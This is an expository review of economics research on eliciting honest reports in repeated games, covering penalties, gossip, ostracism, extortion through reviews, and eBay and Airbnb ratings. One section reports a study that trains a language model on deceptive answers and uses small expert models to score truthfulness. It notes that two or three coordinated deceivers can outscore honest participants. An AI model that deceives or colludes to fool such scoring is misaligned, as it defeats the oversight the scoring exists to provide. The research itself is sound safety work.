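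The penalty has to be larger when checks are rarer. *Eliciting Truthful Reports with Partial Signals in Repeated Games* (Wu, Khodabakhsh and colleagues, 2021) calculates how large it must be in a model of electricity billing. A household with solar panels uses the same amount of electricity in each of T rounds, reports its usage, and pays for the amount it reports. In each round, the utility sees the true usage with probability p. The household must report the truth if the utility sees its usage, but can report zero if the utility sees nothing.

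The utility adds a penalty of r times the difference between the household's current report and its previous one. A household that has been reporting zero pays this when the utility finally sees its true usage. Wu and colleagues prove that the household is honest in every round if and only if

r ≥ (1 − (1−p)^T) / (p − p(1−p)^(T−1)).

With p = 0.1, the penalty rate must be at least 19 in a game of two rounds, 10.5 in one of 12 rounds and just over 10 in a very long one. This minimum approaches 1/p as the game gets longer. A household that starts lying in a long game expects to save its bill for 1/p rounds before the utility catches it, so the penalty must be at least 1/p bills. The penalty must be larger in short games because the game may end before the utility catches the household.

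If the rate is slightly too low, the household lies until the utility first sees its true usage and is honest from then on. If the rate is much too low, the household keeps lying whenever it can. If the utility sees a continuously varying share of the true usage, no finite penalty makes the household completely honest, but a finite penalty can still bring its reports close to the truth.

This penalty relies on the household's usage staying the same, so that a changed report is evidence of a lie. A donor may give today and refuse tomorrow, so a change in reports about a donor doesn't show that anyone lied. The group can instead check individual reports, and a similar calculation applies. In the donation game, a donor could pay a recipient up to 1 to hide a refusal. If the group checks one report in ten, the punishment for a false one must exceed 10. At δ = 0.9, a recipient expects future payoffs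 of 16.6, so permanent exclusion is a large enough punishment even if the group checks only one report in 16. At a lower discount factor, the recipient loses less from exclusion, so the group has to check more often.

### Peer prediction among language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to answers written by language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. A separate and often much smaller model, the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer twice, once on its own and once after reading another participant's answer. The second participant's score is

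ln P(first answer | second answer) − ln P(first answer).

An answer scores well if it helps the expert predict what others wrote. Subtracting the second term has a similar purpose to the comparison across tasks. In theory, if all participants always give the same answer, the expert already expects it, and everyone scores 0. Qiu and colleagues prove that if all participants and experts share a prior, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives higher scores. With different priors, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when there are many participants and experts drawn from the same population.

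For the training experiment, the researchers collected 37,079 questions from 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine and law. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer whichever answer in each pair had the higher peer prediction score. The model regained most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters and nobody gave it the correct answers. Training on grades from a judge model helped less, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

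Small experts also did well at telling honest participants from ones instructed to deceive. When the participants were 5 to 20 times larger than the judge, the judge's grades were worse than random guesses, while peer prediction still worked with a size difference of over 100 times. Qiu and colleagues argue that this happens because a weak expert cannot work out the answer itself, so it relies more on what it reads, and a misleading answer does more damage to its predictions.

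The results vary widely with the choice of models and subject. In comparisons of an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the pairing of expert and participant. Scores correlated closely with accuracy in mathematics (0.80) and biology (0.82), but hardly at all in the humanities (0.02), and negatively in general knowledge (−0.56). On individual answers, scores from an expert with 7 billion parameters were negatively correlated with correctness. Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing an expert by testing candidates on tasks with known answers, which requires some of the checking against the truth that peer prediction was meant to replace.

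The experiments are better evidence about scoring than about strategic honesty. In most of them, prompts determined which participants lied, and none of the participants could choose its reports with later rounds in mind. The only model that misled people without being prompted to had learned to do so through ordinary training on human feedback, and small experts were effective against it too. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and they answered exam-style questions, which is quite different from reporting whether a partner cheated.

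Qiu and colleagues also varied the number of deceivers among four participants. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored lower than the honest participants, but two or three deceivers scored higher. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest participants still outscored two deceivers, and the results against three were mixed. Even then, a participant that switched from honesty to deception on its own generally lowered its score. The theorems cover only this kind of lone deviation. The participants in these tests were also copies of a single model, so they may make the same mistakes and agree without being right.

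## Will an agent that has been cheated say so?

When an agent cheats its partner in private, the victim is the only other agent that knows, so comparing reports helps only if the victim makes one. In the donation game, the victim lost nothing by reporting it. *Ostracism and Forgiveness* (Ali and Miller, 2016) studies partnerships in which agents choose how much to do for each other. In these partnerships, a victim may do better by hiding that it was cheated, even if it would face no retaliation for reporting it.

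### Ann, Bob and Carol

The example has three agents, Ann, Bob and Carol, and each pair forms a partnership. Each pair meets at random moments, λ times per unit of time on average, and both partners then choose how much effort to make. An effort of a reduces an agent's own payoff by a² and raises its partner's by a + a², so if both choose a, each gains a. An agent that makes no effort while its partner chooses a gains a + a². Cheating therefore brings an extra a², which grows faster with a than the gain from cooperating does. The question is how much effort the three can sustain.

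Only the two partners know that a meeting took place and what happened there. Agents discount the future at rate r, so a payoff t units of time away has weight e^(−rt). The figures below use λ = 1 and r = 0.1, a discount factor of about 0.90 per unit of time. If both partners always choose a, the partnership is worth λa/r, or 10a, in future payoffs to each.

Suppose first that only the victim punishes. If Ann cheats Bob, he never makes an effort for her again, but Carol carries on as before. Ann cooperates if

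a + a² ≤ a + λa/r,

so the highest sustainable effort is λ/r = 10.

Now suppose that all information comes out automatically. If Ann cheats Bob, she loses Carol as well, and the condition becomes

a + a² ≤ a + 2λa/r.

The maximum doubles to 2λ/r = 20. After shunning Ann, Bob and Carol continue with each other at 10, the most two agents can sustain on their own.

In the third case, Ann can hide what she did, but Bob tells Carol when he next meets her. Ann may meet Carol first and cheat her too. The chance that Carol has met neither of them by time t is e^(−2λt), so the prospect of cheating her is worth λ/(r+2λ), or about 0.48, times a + a². Ann cooperates if

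(a + a²)(1 + λ/(r+2λ)) ≤ a + 2λa/r,

which gives a maximum of (λ/r)(r+4λ)/(r+3λ), or about 13.2. Gossip would therefore raise effort by about a third, provided that Bob talks.

### What Bob gains by keeping quiet

Suppose all three have been working at 13.2 when Ann cheats Bob. He then meets Carol, who has heard nothing. If he tells her, the two of them shun Ann and continue at 10, so he gets 10 now and 100 in later payoffs. If he says nothing, Carol makes an effort of 13.2, and he can make none and collect 13.2 + 13.2², or about 188. Carol will never cooperate with him again, but he is still 78 better off than if he had told her. He tells the truth only if

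a + a² ≤ λ/r + (λ/r)² = 110,

which brings the maximum effort back to 10. Bob is honest only at levels of effort that the agents could sustain without any reports.

Before Ann cheated, Bob stood to lose two partnerships by cheating Carol. Once he and Carol shun Ann for good, he has only one left to lose. Ali and Miller call the partnership he can no longer lose "social collateral". Bob is willing to punish Ann and would not mind if Carol did too. But if Carol learns that Ann cheated, she has reason to trust Bob less, and he can exploit her as long as she doesn't know.

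It matters that agents can adjust their effort. If only one level of effort were possible, either Bob and Carol could sustain it on their own, in which case nobody would need reports, or they could not, in which case their cooperation would end as soon as they shunned Ann.

### How far the result extends

Ali and Miller define permanent ostracism as a norm under which innocent agents tell each other everything they know, cooperate with each other, and never again cooperate with anyone they know to have cheated. They prove in Theorem 1 that, in any group of three or more agents, no equilibrium of this kind gives any agent a higher expected payoff than it would get if only victims punished cheaters.

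In the proof, two agents are supposed to cooperate above the level that a pair can sustain alone, but every other agent has cheated one of them since they last met. If the victim reports this, the two have only each other left to cooperate with and must reduce their effort. If the victim keeps quiet, its partner makes the higher effort and the victim can take advantage of it.

The theorem holds even though messages here are evidence that Bob can't invent, because he only has to leave out one meeting. If messages were cheap talk, he would have more ways to lie and no new reason to be honest.

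In a large group, the event in the proof is very unlikely. Suppose 20 agents always work at 13.2 with anyone they consider innocent, and only Ann has cheated. If Bob reports her and keeps cooperating with the other 18, his expected payoff is about 2,394. If he hides her cheating and cheats everyone he can, it is about 1,711, even if the news spreads only through his first victim. On these assumptions, Bob does better by staying silent only when Carol is the last partner who hasn't cheated him. Theorem 1 still applies, because permanent ostracism requires honesty after every possible history, but it is more worrying for three agents than for 20. In the large populations of very patient agents that Sugaya and Wolitzky study, the need to motivate honesty does not ultimately limit cooperation.

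Bob can also get away with silence only because Carol doesn't know that he met Ann. If meeting times were public, Carol could ask for the evidence and treat a refusal as an admission. Ali and Miller describe a scheme in which partners sign and time-stamp a document before they meet and send it to a public register. Permanent ostracism then works. But the register doesn't help if it is the only evidence, because Ann and Bob would both say they had cooperated.

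Asking both at once is not much better. If Bob is going to reveal the truth, Ann gains nothing by hiding it, so there is an equilibrium in which both reveal it. But both would be better off if neither did, and a tiny disadvantage to revealing it is enough to make them keep quiet.

### Why forgiving Ann gives Bob a reason to talk

Bob has less to lose after reporting Ann because her exclusion is permanent. If the group takes cheaters back after a while, he can expect to work with her again. But if he cheats Carol in the meantime, the others may still be shunning him when Ann returns. Carol can therefore trust him with more than 10 even when she knows about Ann.

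In Ali and Miller's construction, each agent has its own public clock that rings at random times, and the others forgive an agent when its clock rings. Agents cooperate at the same level with everyone they consider innocent, so exposing Ann no longer reduces what Carol does for Bob. Theorem 2 states that if

r < 2λ(n − 3),

where n is the number of agents, an equilibrium with temporary ostracism gives them strictly more than permanent ostracism does. With three agents the right side is zero, so this scheme needs at least four.

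Each agent's forgiveness has to be timed separately. Under an amnesty like Ellison's, Bob would regain his good name at the same moment as Ann, so her return would give him no extra reason to behave well. In an online appendix, Ali and Miller prove that synchronized forgiveness does no better than punishment by the victim alone.

Forgiveness also weakens the threat that keeps Ann honest. The appendix gives the conditions for four agents, which imply the following when λ = 1 and r = 0.1.

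| Average time until forgiveness | Highest sustainable effort |
|---|---|
| Never | 10.0 |
| 67 | 10.6 |
| 20 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 7.4 |

The best choice is to shun a cheater for about 67 units of time on average, but this raises effort by only 6%. If four agents could hide nothing, permanent ostracism would sustain an effort of 30. In this example, forgiveness recovers very little of the effort lost to concealment.

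A scheme that lets cheaters return only after making amends does much better. With three agents, Ann can redeem herself by making an effort once while her partner makes none. Ali and Miller set that effort so that she loses as much by making it as she gains from coming back. In the example, she gains 278, so the effort must be about 16.7. Forgiveness then doesn't weaken deterrence, because she gains nothing overall by returning, while Bob regains a partner and may himself benefit from her effort. This restores the full 13.2. Ali and Miller found it hard to extend the scheme to four or more agents, because the agents may not agree on who is guilty.

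In the version with clocks, a victim is indifferent between reporting and staying silent, like the recipient in the donation game, so Ann could still keep him silent with a small bribe.

Ali and Miller argue that their result helps explain why field studies of traders and of communities that share resources often find forgiveness, even though earlier theories favoured permanent exclusion. That is plausible, but groups have other reasons to forgive, such as the chance that they punished an innocent member by mistake.

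### Rewarding the whistleblower

Carol could also pay Bob for his report. At an effort of 13.2, he needs 78 to make up for giving up the chance to cheat her. She has good reason to pay, since she would lose 175 if he cheated her. After his report, their partnership is worth 110 to her, so if Bob would end it unless she paid, paying leaves her 32 better off. Ali and Miller confirm that such payments can support more effort than 10.

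Their appendix shows that such rewards are limited. In the worst case everyone else has cheated Bob, so the reward has to come from his partnership with Carol, and two agents on their own can promise each other only a limited amount. Theorem 4 therefore requires that an agent get no more by hiding the truth and cheating its partner than the most it could get in any equilibrium between the two of them alone. In the example, Carol would give at most 110, which brings Bob's total from reporting to 220. That satisfies his truth-telling constraint up to an effort of about 14.3, so the limit on rewards does not rule out the 13.2 that Ann's own constraint allows.

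When partners are in symmetric positions and act alike, the theorem limits what each can earn from the partnership to what it would earn in the two-agent equilibrium that is best for it. This limit is less restrictive than it may sound, because the theorem allows both partners to earn that much at the same time, even if each one's best equilibrium would leave the other with very little. Rewards are also safer here than with cheap talk, where Carol might reward false accusations.

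### Markets in which one side pays first

Bob hides the truth in order to cheat Carol, so a victim who cannot cheat anyone should have no reason to hide anything. Ali and Miller (2022), in *Communication and Cooperation in Markets*, apply this idea to trade between buyers and sellers. A buyer pays a price p for a good of quality q, which is worth q to him and costs the seller c(q). Higher quality costs more per unit of value, so the highest sustainable ratio of cost to value measures how much trade the market can support. Buyers also meet each other to exchange news, as do sellers.

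If payment and delivery happen at the same time, both sides are tempted to cheat. Suppose λ and r are equal, so that each pair meets rather rarely for its level of patience. When only victims punish, the buyer will pay at most half of what the good is worth to him, and the seller will spend at most half of the price on making it. So they can trade only goods that cost at most a quarter of their value to make. Ali and Miller prove that permanent ostracism cannot improve on this because, as before, a buyer who knows that other sellers have cheated him prefers to hide it and cheat the next one.

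If the buyer pays first, he can't gain by holding back money, because the seller will simply not deliver. Only the seller is tempted, and the maximum ratio is

c(q)/q = (Bλ − (B−1)rv) / (r + Bλ),

where B is the number of buyers and v is the discounted chance that a cheating seller reaches another given buyer before the news does. The table shows what this means when λ equals r and there are nine buyers. The last row assumes that news travels instantly (v = 0).

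| Who is tempted | Who punishes | Highest ratio of cost to value |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer and seller | The victim | 25% |
| Buyer and seller | Everyone who hears of it | 25% |
| Seller | The victim | 50% |
| Seller | Everyone who hears of it | 90% |

Removing the buyer's temptation doubles the ratio, and reports then raise it from 50% to 90%. The market would reach the same 90% if Ali and Miller forced all innocent traders to tell the truth, so honesty no longer limits the volume of trade. When both the buyer and the seller are tempted, reports do not raise the ratio.

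Buyers pay in advance, so sellers don't need to know whether a buyer has other relationships to lose. A buyer's report about one seller therefore doesn't affect how other sellers treat him. This argument works even if reports are cheap talk. It fails if agents sometimes buy and sometimes sell, because a cheated buyer may then keep quiet so that he can cheat when it is his turn to sell.

The same benefit is available if a contract or a court controls one side's conduct. Ali and Miller cite a manufacturer whose contracts specified in detail what its suppliers had to do, but did not stop the manufacturer from stealing their innovations. It formed a council through which the suppliers could share information. In the model's terms, the suppliers had no opportunity to cheat, so the manufacturer could rely on them to report honestly on its conduct. Nineteenth-century French credit markets also fit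 the model, because lenders had to lend before borrowers decided whether to repay. These interpretations of existing case studies do not test the theory.

eBay is a harder case. Ali and Miller connect its switch to rating only sellers with PayPal, which secured the buyer's payment and so left only the seller able to cheat. But the switch also stopped sellers from retaliating, so it is impossible to tell which effect mattered more. Nor did it make victims talkative. Pei cites a 2015 study by Nosko and Tadelis in which only 0.07% of eBay reviews were negative, although a much larger share of buyers were dissatisfied and had complained to customer service.

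In the model, a buyer who pays first is indifferent about what he says, so the effort of writing a review or the fear of an angry seller is enough to keep him quiet. Ali and Miller acknowledge this and suggest rewarding buyers who report, or collecting reports so that the seller cannot work out who complained. They also warn that buyers may use the power their reports give them over the seller to extort better terms. *The Use and Misuse of Coordinated Punishments* (Barron and Guo, 2021) analyses this problem in detail.

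## What stops an agent from using the threat of a false report?

The more harm a bad report does, the more its target will give up to avoid it. In the donation game with permanent ostracism, a donor loses 19.4 in future payoffs if the recipient reports it as a defector. A recipient who can credibly threaten a false report can therefore demand almost 19.4, whereas a gift takes only 1 from the donor.

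Barron and Guo model this kind of extortion with one principal, who plays forever, and a sequence of agents, who each deal with her once. On Airbnb, for example, the principal would be a guest and the agents her hosts. Each round has three steps.

1. The agent chooses how hard to work and makes a threat, which is a rule that fixes the message he will send after each possible payment. The principal sees both.
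2. The principal decides how much to pay him.
3. The agent sends the message that his rule prescribes, and everyone sees it.

Later agents see the messages but not the work, the threat or the payment.

### Why nobody works

Suppose effort e is worth e to the principal and costs the agent e²/20. The best effort is then 10, which costs the agent 5 and leaves a net gain of 5. If agents cannot make threats, each can work at this level, receive 5 and truthfully report whether the principal paid. Later agents stop working if she didn't. At δ = 0.9, her future gains are worth 45, so she prefers to pay. If an agent shirks, he sends the same message whether she pays or not, so she pays him nothing.

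An agent can instead do no work and threaten to send the bad report unless the principal pays him 4.99. She was willing to pay 5 to avoid that report, so she pays the 4.99, and he saves himself the effort. Every agent can do the same, so none of them works. The principal then has no future gains to protect, so a bad report can't hurt her and she has no reason to pay anyone. Barron and Guo prove that no work and no pay is the only equilibrium outcome, however patient she is.

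The proof assumes that agents commit to their threats. Once the principal has refused to pay, an agent neither gains nor loses by punishing her, because he will never deal with her again. This indifference lets him carry out the threat, just as it let witnesses report honestly in the donation game. Barron and Guo acknowledge in a 2019 draft that without commitment, there is always an equilibrium in which agents don't follow through. They also show that a mild preference for keeping one's word can replace commitment, and that a similar problem arises if the principal and the agent bargain over the message. Agents who strictly prefer to tell the truth, even about their own shirking, would not extort.

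So the model shows that extortion can destroy cooperation, not that it always will. Extortion does happen in practice. Barron and Guo cite a 2019 investigation by Conti, who found a network of Airbnb hosts that changed guests' accommodation at the last minute. Guests were entitled to ask for a refund, but the hosts wrote scathing reviews of those who complained.

Even a minority of extorters affects how the other agents behave. Suppose that 20% of agents can commit to threats, and the rest are honest and work for fair pay. If the principal still loses 5 from a bad report, honest agents work at 10, but she also pays 5 to each extorter, so her average gain falls from 5 to 3 per round. If she loses only 3.2 from a bad report, she won't pay any agent more than that. Honest agents then work at only 8, but her average gain is slightly higher, at 3.2 per round. In the equilibrium that is best for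 the principal, the group therefore punishes less harshly than it would if nobody extorted, and honest agents work less.

### Tying leverage to effort

An agent's leverage is the most he can reduce the principal's payoff through his choice of message, measured as the difference between her continuation payoffs after the best and worst messages he could send. If he can reduce her payoff by 10 whether or not he works, he shirks and demands 10. If instead his leverage is 10 when he works and 4 when he shirks, he gets 10 minus the cost of his effort by working and 4 by shirking, so he works whenever effort costs at most 6. Making the punishment equally harsher in both cases would not help, because his incentive to work depends only on how much more leverage he has when he works.

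One way to create this difference is to investigate the agent's effort. Suppose an investigation has a 90% chance of publicly confirming his work if he worked, and a 30% chance of mistakenly doing so if he shirked. Later agents act on his complaint only if the investigation confirms his work. If a complaint they act on costs the principal 10, the agent's expected leverage is 9 if he works and 3 if he shirks, so he is again willing to work at a cost of up to 6. He keeps 3 after the cost of his effort, because with less he would do better by shirking and demanding 3.

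The table shows how this surplus depends on the quality of the investigation when effort costs 6 and good work passes 90% of the time.

| Share of shirkers who pass | Punishment needed | Payment to a worker | Worker's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.7 | 6.0 | 0 |
| 30% | 10.0 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 15.0 | 13.5 | 7.5 |

Agents therefore have a reason to prefer lenient investigations, which matters if, for example, a union decides how to investigate its members' grievances. Their surplus also reduces what the principal expects to gain from later agents, so she has less to lose from a bad report. This limits how much effort any agent's leverage can support.

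Investigating whether the principal paid usually doesn't help, even though that is what the complaint is about. If a shirking agent demands 10 and the principal refuses, the investigation will correctly find that she didn't pay him, but it won't show that he did nothing to earn the money. Barron and Guo find an exception when the evidence makes the principal exactly indifferent between two payments, so that she is willing to pay an agent who worked more than one who shirked. This requires an unusual relationship between the payment and the chance of a favourable finding, and the principal is sometimes punished even though nobody cheated.

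A lasting relationship between the principal and each agent works better. Suppose that good relations after the job are worth 2 to each of them, and that a bad report costs the principal 2. If she refuses to pay an agent who worked, she loses both, so he can demand 4. If he shirked, relations stay good only if she refuses to pay him. Refusing then costs her 2 through the report but preserves a relationship worth 2 to her, so he can demand nothing. He also has to give her 2 to keep the relationship going. Shirking therefore costs him the 4 he could have demanded plus the 2 he gives her, so he works if effort costs him no more than 6.

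In general, if the principal is patient enough, a relationship can support effort that costs up to three times what it is worth to each side. A harsher report does not raise this limit. If the report cost the principal 10, a worker could demand 12 and a shirker 8, and the gap between their demands would still be 4.

Barron and Guo illustrate the danger of weak relationships with General Motors' plant in Fremont, California. In the 1980s, workers there threatened to file grievances to get away with absenteeism and drug use on the job. Productivity was very low, and the plant closed. Toyota later reopened it in a joint venture with General Motors, and productivity was much higher with almost all the same unionized workers. The case fits the theory, but new management changes many things at once, so other changes may also explain the improvement.

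### A judge who might take bribes

A trusted third party can also judge each complaint. In 1990, Milgrom, North and Weingast modelled this role as a "law merchant" who keeps records for traders at medieval fairs. Traders play the prisoner's dilemma with a new partner every round, and know nothing about that partner's past unless they ask the law merchant.

Before trading, each pays him a fee of Q to learn whether the other owes an unpaid judgment. If neither does, both cooperate. A victim can appeal at a cost of C, and the law merchant then finds out what happened and orders a cheater to pay J. He has no power to collect the money, but nobody will cooperate with a trader who hasn't paid. If the cheater's payment reaches the victim in full, the system is an equilibrium when

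(1−Q)δ/(1−δ) ≥ J ≥ max(G, C),

where G is the gain from cheating a cooperator, as before. With Q = 0.2, C = 0.3, G = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, J can be anything from 0.5 to 7.2. If it were lower, cheating would pay. If it were higher, cheaters would refuse to pay and give up trading, so victims would have no reason to appeal.

Victims here have a strict incentive to report if J is greater than C, because they receive the money. A false complaint costs 0.3 and wins nothing, so it is no use as a threat. But the law merchant can now extort a trader with a clean record by demanding a bribe and threatening to tell its partner that the trader has an unpaid judgment.

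Milgrom and his co-authors describe an equilibrium in which traders refuse such demands even if the law merchant is certain to carry out his threat. A trader that pays once expects him to take everything it could earn in every later round. It therefore has no future worth protecting, and would cheat its current partner for a payoff of at most 1.3 after the fee. If it refuses, it earns nothing in this round but expects 7.2 from later ones. It refuses, and the law merchant loses his fee for the round. As long as he earns something from each trade, he does better not to ask. This works if

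G ≤ (1−Q)(2δ−1)/(1−δ).

With the same fee and temptation, traders need a discount factor of about 0.62. If they could be sure the law merchant was honest, 0.38 would be enough.

This protection depends on what traders expect. If a trader believed that a single bribe would settle the matter, it would pay up to 0.8 to trade in that round. The model also leaves out the case that the paper treats as the most difficult, in which a trader with an unpaid judgment bribes the law merchant to hide it. Both gain from this, so neither has a reason to refuse.

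The model's historical example, the Champagne fairs, is also in dispute. The fairs were a centre of European trade in the 12th and 13th centuries. Naked Capitalism's *Medieval Champagne Fairs* (2015), which cites research by Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), states that the fairs had no private judges and relied on public courts. The model's logic doesn't depend on the example, but if the claim is right, the fairs are not evidence that private judges can make such a system work.

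*On Modes of Economic Governance* (Dixit, 2001) analyses intermediaries who sell information or enforcement for profit. One example comes from Gambetta's study of the Sicilian mafia. A cattle breeder and a butcher each expected the other to cheat, so both paid a man called Peppe to bring them to an agreement. Peppe took 2% for information and more if he also guaranteed the deal.

Dixit points out that such an intermediary must credibly promise not to use his information for extortion or to double-cross a customer, for example by taking a bribe from the other side to let it cheat. The intermediary is easier to discipline than an ordinary trader because he deals with each customer repeatedly, even if two customers rarely meet.

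Suppose a trader would pay the intermediary up to 0.5 for permission to cheat a customer, who would then leave for good. At δ = 0.9, the intermediary stays honest if he earns at least about 0.056 per round from that customer, because those future profits are worth 0.5. An intermediary who earns no profit has nothing to lose by taking the bribe. Dixit finds that private intermediaries can improve on having no enforcement, but don't achieve the best outcome for society.

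### When harsh punishment makes accusations worthless

Sometimes the accused makes the threats. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) studies a manager who may mistreat employees. Each employee knows only whether the manager mistreated him, and then decides whether to accuse the manager. He is more willing to accuse if he was mistreated, but a grudge against the manager or sympathy for him may also affect the decision. If an employee accuses the manager and the judge acquits, the manager retaliates against the employee. The judge convicts only if the probability of guilt is high enough, say 90%.

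With one employee, harsh punishment works well. If the judge convicted after every accusation, the manager would never offend, and the judge would then have no reason to believe the accusations. So in equilibrium, the judge rarely convicts when the punishment is severe. The employee fears retaliation, so he accuses the manager only if his feelings are unusually strong.

Fear of retaliation makes an employee's accusation more credible. Suppose employees' feelings follow a bell curve, and an employee makes an accusation if his feelings are at least two standard deviations above average, or one if he has been mistreated. Mistreatment then makes him about 7 times as likely to accuse. If fear of retaliation raises both thresholds by two standard deviations, it makes him about 43 times as likely. As the punishment increases without limit, accusations become almost perfectly informative and offences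 almost disappear. This requires that a failed accusation harms the accuser, because otherwise the thresholds would not change.

With two employees, the result reverses if the judge asks whether the manager committed at least one offence. Pei and Strulovici show that when punishment is severe, the judge convicts only if both employees accuse the manager. If one accusation sometimes led to conviction, two always would, and the manager would never offend. Since a single accusation can't convict him, he mistreats at most one employee.

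A mistreated employee therefore knows that his colleague has nothing true to report, and expects to face retaliation alone. A well-treated employee thinks his colleague may have been mistreated, which makes him more willing to add a false accusation. The two thresholds move closer together until an accusation is almost no evidence of mistreatment. In this version of the model, every conviction depends on at least one false accusation.

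The manager also offends more. If two accusations raise the odds of guilt by only 10%, the judge can reach 90% certainty only if guilt was already about 89% likely before the accusations. As that increase in the odds shrinks to zero, the probability that the manager offends approaches 90%, the judge's standard of proof. More witnesses make matters worse, because the judge requires all of them to accuse him when punishment is severe.

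Judging each charge separately avoids the problem. One accusation no longer adds to the effect of another, so the manager decides on each offence independently and a victim has no reason to think he is the only one. As with a single employee, accusations become informative and offences rare. But the judge must follow this rule even when the results are uncomfortable. Someone who is 99% likely to have committed one of two offences, but equally likely to have committed either, has a 49.5% chance of being guilty of each. A judge who requires more than 50% would acquit him and convict someone who is 51% likely to have committed a single offence.

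If a firm or court can't commit to this, milder punishment may deter more offences. For some intermediate punishments, a single accusation can be enough to convict. The manager then mistreats either both employees or neither, so a victim can expect his colleague to support him. Fewer managers offend, but those who do have more victims. Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, also consider rewarding a lone accuser. The reward offsets the retaliation, but somebody has to fund it, and it gives the manager and his employees a reason to collude.

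These results apply when accusations are the only evidence and punishments become extremely large. They are a reason for caution about very severe penalties in such cases, but they don't imply that a second witness is generally harmful.

### Retaliation on eBay and Airbnb

eBay's decision to stop sellers from giving buyers negative ratings offers a test of whether removing a threat improves conduct. When it announced the change in January 2008, eBay wrote that buyers were "more afraid than ever to leave honest, accurate feedback". According to its data, sellers left retaliatory feedback eight times as often as buyers did. Buyers had already found a partial defence, which was to leave negative ratings close to the deadline, when the seller had less time to respond.

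Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, compared sellers before and after the change took effect in May 2008. They used a second set of ratings, which eBay had introduced a year earlier and left unchanged, because buyers might now leave more negative ratings in the main system for the same service. In the second set, buyers gave one to five stars for the accuracy of the description, communication, shipping speed and shipping charges. eBay published only the averages, so a buyer could praise a seller in the public rating and give him low scores for the same sale without the seller knowing who had given them.

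Klein and colleagues collected ratings from July 2006 to July 2009 for about 15,000 users who were selling in five categories, including laptops and trading cards, in May 2007. Buyer satisfaction rose significantly after the change, and sellers did not leave the market at a higher rate. In an earlier version of the paper, Klein and colleagues reported that satisfaction rose especially for sellers who had poor ratings before the change. They conclude that existing sellers made more effort because buyers could now complain without fear.

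*Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, by Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan, also finds that quality improved after the same change, but explains it differently. It attributes 49% to 77% of the improvement to low-quality sellers leaving or losing market share, and the rest to better service. The studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. A bad seller can lose customers without leaving, and Klein and colleagues' sample overrepresents large, professional sellers. Both explanations support the view that the threat of retaliation had protected sellers who gave poor service. But eBay changed the rule for all sellers at once, so neither study could compare them with similar eBay sellers under the old rule.

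Buyers can still threaten sellers when ratings are one-sided. Etsy, a marketplace for handmade goods, forbids buyers from using negative reviews to force a refund or extra items, but it has limited ability to police threats made outside its messaging system. eBay abolished an option that let buyers and sellers withdraw their ratings by agreement, to stop them from bargaining over good ones.

A platform can instead keep ratings in both directions and reveal them at the same time, as Airbnb did in the experiment studied by Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021). A host then can't write his review in response to the guest's. But this wouldn't stop the hosts Conti described, who punished guests for requesting refunds, because a host learns of the request whether or not he can see the guest's review. Barron and Guo's analysis suggests that Airbnb should investigate whether the host provided what he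 promised, and give his complaint more weight if he did. The investigation would also have to withstand guests who fabricate evidence of a bad stay to discredit an honest host.

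## Does honest reporting get easier or harder as the network grows?

As a network grows, a cheater becomes less likely to meet its victim again, so the group depends more on reports. But each report has to reach more agents before it can hurt the cheater. In *Communication and Community Enforcement*, Sugaya and Wolitzky compare these effects by letting the number of agents N and the discount factor δ rise together. Agents meet at random to play the prisoner's dilemma with fixed G and L. They recognise and remember their partners, and each has a small, fixed chance of being a bad type. The outcome depends on how N compares with 1/(1−δ), the average number of rounds in the game.

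- If (1−δ)N goes to 0, agents can cooperate without messages, because each pair meets often enough to police itself.
- If (1−δ)N goes to infinity and agents can't send messages, cooperation vanishes in every Nash equilibrium.
- If (1−δ) log N goes to 0 and partners can talk before they act, agents can cooperate.

With a million agents and δ = 0.999, (1−δ)N is 1,000 but (1−δ) log N is about 0.014. The theorems concern limits, so they don't establish what happens in a market with these numbers. But if G is 0.5, about 500 agents would have to shun a cheater to deter it, by the same arithmetic as for the market of 400.

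### Why agents need to know who cheated

Contagion can also sustain cooperation if there are no bad types and (1−δ) log N goes to 0. Bad types make contagion fail, and Sugaya and Wolitzky prove in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* that no other strategy can then sustain cooperation when agents are anonymous.

If a rational agent switches to permanent defection, the group looks exactly as it would with one more bad type. If a large group has about 10,000 bad types, one more makes almost no difference to how the others behave, so the agent gains by defecting and loses almost nothing. In equilibrium, rational agents must therefore cooperate very rarely. With G = L = 0.5 and 1% bad types, the proof implies that they cooperate at most 98% of the time in a group of 400, 20% in a group of 10,000 and 2% in a group of a million. These limits hold however patient the agents are, even if (1−δ)N is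 close to zero.

Accurate reports don't solve this problem unless agents also have names to attach them to. The theorem holds even if everyone sees every action, because agents still can't treat a cheater differently when they meet one. Sugaya and Wolitzky cite a model by Deb in which anonymous agents use messages to give themselves names.

*Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, an early draft by Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), suggests that anonymous agents could also split into smaller groups. If 1% of agents were bad types, 82% of groups of 20 would contain none. But members would give up trade with everyone outside their group.

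Being able to identify individual agents is not always enough either. In *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) consider voluntary contributions to a public good when some agents never contribute. They show that a large group can't provide the good just by paying contributors individually. It must also be able to penalize those who don't contribute.

### How much information a message must carry

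If agents can recognise one another but can't talk, each learns only whether its partner cooperated, which is one bit per round. Sugaya and Wolitzky use information theory to show that this is too little to keep track of everyone.

Sugaya and Wolitzky's argument is easiest to follow with voting. In a close majority vote among N people, one voter decides the result with a probability of roughly 1/√N. Splitting the voters into k equal groups, each holding its own majority vote, produces k bits and raises that probability to about √(k/N). They prove that, apart from a constant factor, no other way of producing k bits gives the average voter more influence.

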